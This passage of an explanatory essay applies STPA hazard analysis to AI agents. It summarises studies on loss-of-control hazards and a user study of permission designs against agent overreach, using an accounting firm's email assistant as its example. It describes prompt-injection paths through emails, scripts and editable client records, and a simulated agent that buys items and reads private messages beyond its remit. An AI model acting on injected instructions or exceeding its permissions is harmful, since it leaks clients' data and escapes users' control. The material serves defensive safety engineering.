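*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied the method to a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to dose insulin, and programs that generate pictures from text. The steps were still usable, but they had to be adapted because AI systems can be opaque, act on their own and produce widely varying output. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, and retrains them as the analysis finds problems.

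Doshi and colleagues apply STPA to a calendar agent much like the office assistant. They list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. From this they derive a rule precise enough for software to enforce, which is that no email may contain event details that must be kept private from its recipient.

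They then checked a formal model of the agent with a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people about it. This is strong evidence about the formal model but weaker evidence about a real agent, because they had not yet built the software that would intercept the agent's calls.

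In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to analyse a coding agent working inside a typical AI company. They found hazards that can arise even when no component fails. For instance, the company's safety staff might correctly decide to stop the agent, but their approval procedure could take so long that the agent has already done the damage. The researchers worked from public documents and expect that other analysts would identify different hazards from the same material.

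A firm might also ask a language model to do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. The dangers it identifies include someone steering the analysis by tampering with the description of the system, and the tool attributing its results to different versions of the model without notifying anyone. Its remedies include logging every call to the model and recording which version produced each result. A description of the assistant that the assistant itself can edit would be a bad starting point for the accounting firm's analysis.

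Neither Doshi and colleagues nor Carlucci and colleagues attacked a working agent to confirm the dangers they found. Their studies show that STPA can find plausible paths in an agent, but don't show how many real attacks it would have predicted.

### Where an agent differs from a plant

In a reactor, measurements are separate from commands. A false pressure reading can mislead the control computer, but the computer can still issue only the few commands its program allows. An AI office assistant reads email for information, but an email can also contain instructions to do something new. An engineer drawing the agent's control structure therefore has to treat every line that returns text to the model as a possible source of commands.

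One step of the plant method is much less useful for agents. In Security PHA Review, the analyst drops any accident that no computer command could cause. Almost everything an agent does is a computer command, so this step would remove very little. Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP for a related reason. HAZOP assumes that each part of a process has a well-defined purpose, and it doesn't account for an opponent. An engineer can say what "reverse flow" would mean in a pipe, but the possible deviations of an email thread are less clear.

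The physics of a reactor also stays the same, so an analysis of the plant can remain useful for years. A firm may replace its agent's model several times in that period. Carlucci and colleagues call the result a "model swap discontinuity", in which the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the firm's checks are still tuned to the old model.

Changing the model affects the replay results but not who can write to the mailbox, what the files are worth or which rules the software enforces. The engineer therefore has to repeat the 600 replays but can keep most of the rest of the table. The hidden path through the Reports folder would also remain, unless the new model happened to refuse to run an unfamiliar script.

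Finally, many firms may use the same model, so someone who wants to attack the accounting firm's assistant can buy access to that model, build a similar assistant and practise on it. The firm may then see none of the 20 tries, and the first message it receives may be one that works. The attackers behind Triton, by contrast, spent months inside one company's network, and their early attempts shut the plant down.

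The firms could benefit from this too, if they or their supplier pooled their logs. Suppose a violation happens once in 100,000 runs, and 500 firms each have a log of 20,000 runs. About 82% of the firms would find no example in their own logs, but the pooled logs would contain about 100. Plants can share accident reports as well, but a report of an agent's violation is more likely to apply directly to other firms because they use the same model.

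### Written rules, enforced rules and permission

The engineer can respond to each problem by changing the agent's instructions or by changing what the software around it permits.

| Problem | Written instruction | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Client file sent out | Send client files only to addresses in the client's record | The mail server holds any message with a client file unless the address is in the client's record |
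| Folder deleted | Ask before deleting a folder | Deleted files go to the bin (already in place) |
| Credentials read | Do not open the credentials file | The agent's account can't read the file, and a separate program logs in for it |
| Stranger's script run | Do not file attachments in Reports | The agent can run scripts only from a folder that it can't write to |

The instructions are quick to add, but the agent can still break them. The enforced rules can block legitimate work, such as sending a file to a client's new adviser at the client's request. Doshi and colleagues therefore sort enforced rules into four kinds, which block an action, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it. Asking for confirmation seems a natural compromise for the client files, but it works only if users refuse the requests they should refuse.

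*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The last group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

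| Permission design | Participants | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Model reviews, user decides the rest | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| User writes standing rules | 35 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of excess actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who decided every action. It was 14.5 points lower than in the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

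The rules worked as written, and "never" blocked all 31 excess actions it covered. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went through in this group. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked only excess actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

The study doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more when the agent asked. The agent asked them only about actions that their own rules had referred to them, so the approval rates in the table aren't directly comparable. The simulated day also lasted only about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake, and people might be more careful at work. Yan recruited some participants later and put all of these later recruits in the group with standing rules, but the result was similar without them.

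The agent in the study overstepped on its own, so Yan's figures don't measure how people respond to an attacker, but they allow a rough calculation for the accounting firm. Suppose the assistant asks staff before it sends a client file to a new address, and they approve 40% of the improper requests. The attacker's success rate per try falls from 15% to 6%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is still 71%. If staff approve 67%, that chance is 88%. A refusal might alert staff to the attack, which would lower both chances. A persuasive thread might raise both, because the person deciding would read the same plausible mention of the bank that misled the agent.

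The mail server's rule avoids this problem by checking the address against the client's record, but the engineer also has to check who can edit that record. If the assistant can, a stranger could email it a request to update the client's contact details and then ask for the file. The server would still apply the rule, but it would let the message through because the new address would match the record. Only staff should be able to change the record, and they should confirm each new address with the client by phone.
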